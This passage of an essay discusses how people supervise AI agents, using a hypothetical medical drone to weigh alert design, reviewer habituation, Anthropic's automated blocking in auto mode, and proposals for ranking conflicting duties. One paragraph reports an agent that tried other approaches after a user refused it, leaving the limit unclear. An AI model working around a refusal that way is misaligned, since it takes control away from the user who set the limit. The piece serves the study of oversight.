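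Experience may make people less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the reviewers wrote fewer comments. Yu and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had improved, in which case the reviewers were right to approve more.

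Supervisors would probably catch a larger share of bad defaults than the testers did of dangerous commands, because a drone emergency is rarer and more alarming than a request to run a command. But if they did no better than the testers, they would improve on the default in 13.6% of the alerts they answered and accept it in the rest. The average harm prevented by an answer would then fall from 4 to about 0.54. Since waiting adds 1 to the harm, the alert would not be worthwhile even if every supervisor answered in time.

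The form of the request seems to matter too. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but 3% of individual permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that permission requests usually show a command but not its effect on the user's files. An alert about the drone should therefore resemble a plan, stating where the drone will land, who is at risk and what will happen to the blood.

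A refusal can also be ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a user who refused several requests, and the agent then tried another approach. The user could not tell whether the agent still respected the limit they had meant to set. A supervisor who rejects landing on one occupied roof does not want the drone to propose the occupied roof next door, so the alert needs to let the supervisor rule out a kind of landing as well as a particular place.

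Anthropic has responded by applying the rule before alerting a person. In auto mode, an automated check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions individually again. This keeps alerts rare, but it works partly because a blocked command can usually wait. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

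### A ranked list and an agenda

Two proposals from 2026 deal more directly with AI agents whose obligations conflict. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Varshney, 2026) starts from a psychological theory that people judge wrongdoing by picturing an agent harming a vulnerable victim. In this theory, an act seems worse the more intentional it appears, the more vulnerable the victim seems and the more directly the act causes the harm. Varshney multiplies ratings of the three and adjusts the result for culture and the kind of act.

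Suppose observers rate the drone's two possible landings on a scale from 0 to 1, and give both 0.8 for seeming intentional. They rate the tenants' vulnerability at 0.6 and the roof landing's role in causing their injuries at 0.9. They rate the patient's vulnerability at 0.9, but the river landing's role in causing the patient's harm at only 0.4. Multiplying the ratings without any adjustment gives 0.43 for the roof and 0.29 for the river, so the duty to the tenants comes first.

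Varshney would have an agent use such a ranking as follows:

- If it cannot meet both obligations at once, it deals with the more important one first and then turns to the other. The drone would land in the river and immediately request more blood for the patient.
- If the obligations conflict in a way that this cannot resolve, a human review or another form of escalation comes between them.
- If the agent has to depart from what its user expects, it explains why before it acts.

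Varshney also describes an "authority paradox", in which an agent's instructions require it both to defer to people and to decide for itself. A deadline could resolve this, because the agent can defer until the deadline and decide afterwards. His human review has no deadline or default action, so a drone's designers would have to add both.

A more serious problem is that his ranking measures how wrong an act will seem, which can differ from how much harm it does. Varshney notes that people feel less outrage as the number of victims grows, so a ranking based on their reactions could put one identifiable tenant above a hundred anonymous patients. He presents the theory as a description of moral judgement and does not defend it against its rivals, so it is a weak basis for deciding whom a drone should endanger.

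Baum and colleagues propose that the person responsible write an agenda for the agent before it starts work. The agenda lists the agent's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, the considerations it should weigh, and the conditions for calling a human. After each period of use, the person inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda, and may discover commitments they had never written down.

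Supervisors' answers to alerts could help improve the drone's default. If they chose the river in eight of ten emergencies when the default was the roof, the hospital and the operator would have a reason to reconsider it. If they accepted the roof all ten times, that would be weaker evidence for keeping it because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* warns, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. To interpret those approvals, the operator would need to know how long each supervisor looked at the alert and whether they opened the map.

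Baum and colleagues set three technical conditions for such an agenda. People must be able to express the agenda as reasons with exceptions, check the agent's conduct against it, and revise it quickly enough for the changes to take effect before the next inspection. Their account is philosophical, and they leave open whether current systems can meet these conditions. If a high-risk system cannot meet them, they would postpone its use rather than relax the conditions. An operator who cannot tell from the logs why the drone chose a roof would then have to keep it away from towns until the logs show the reason.
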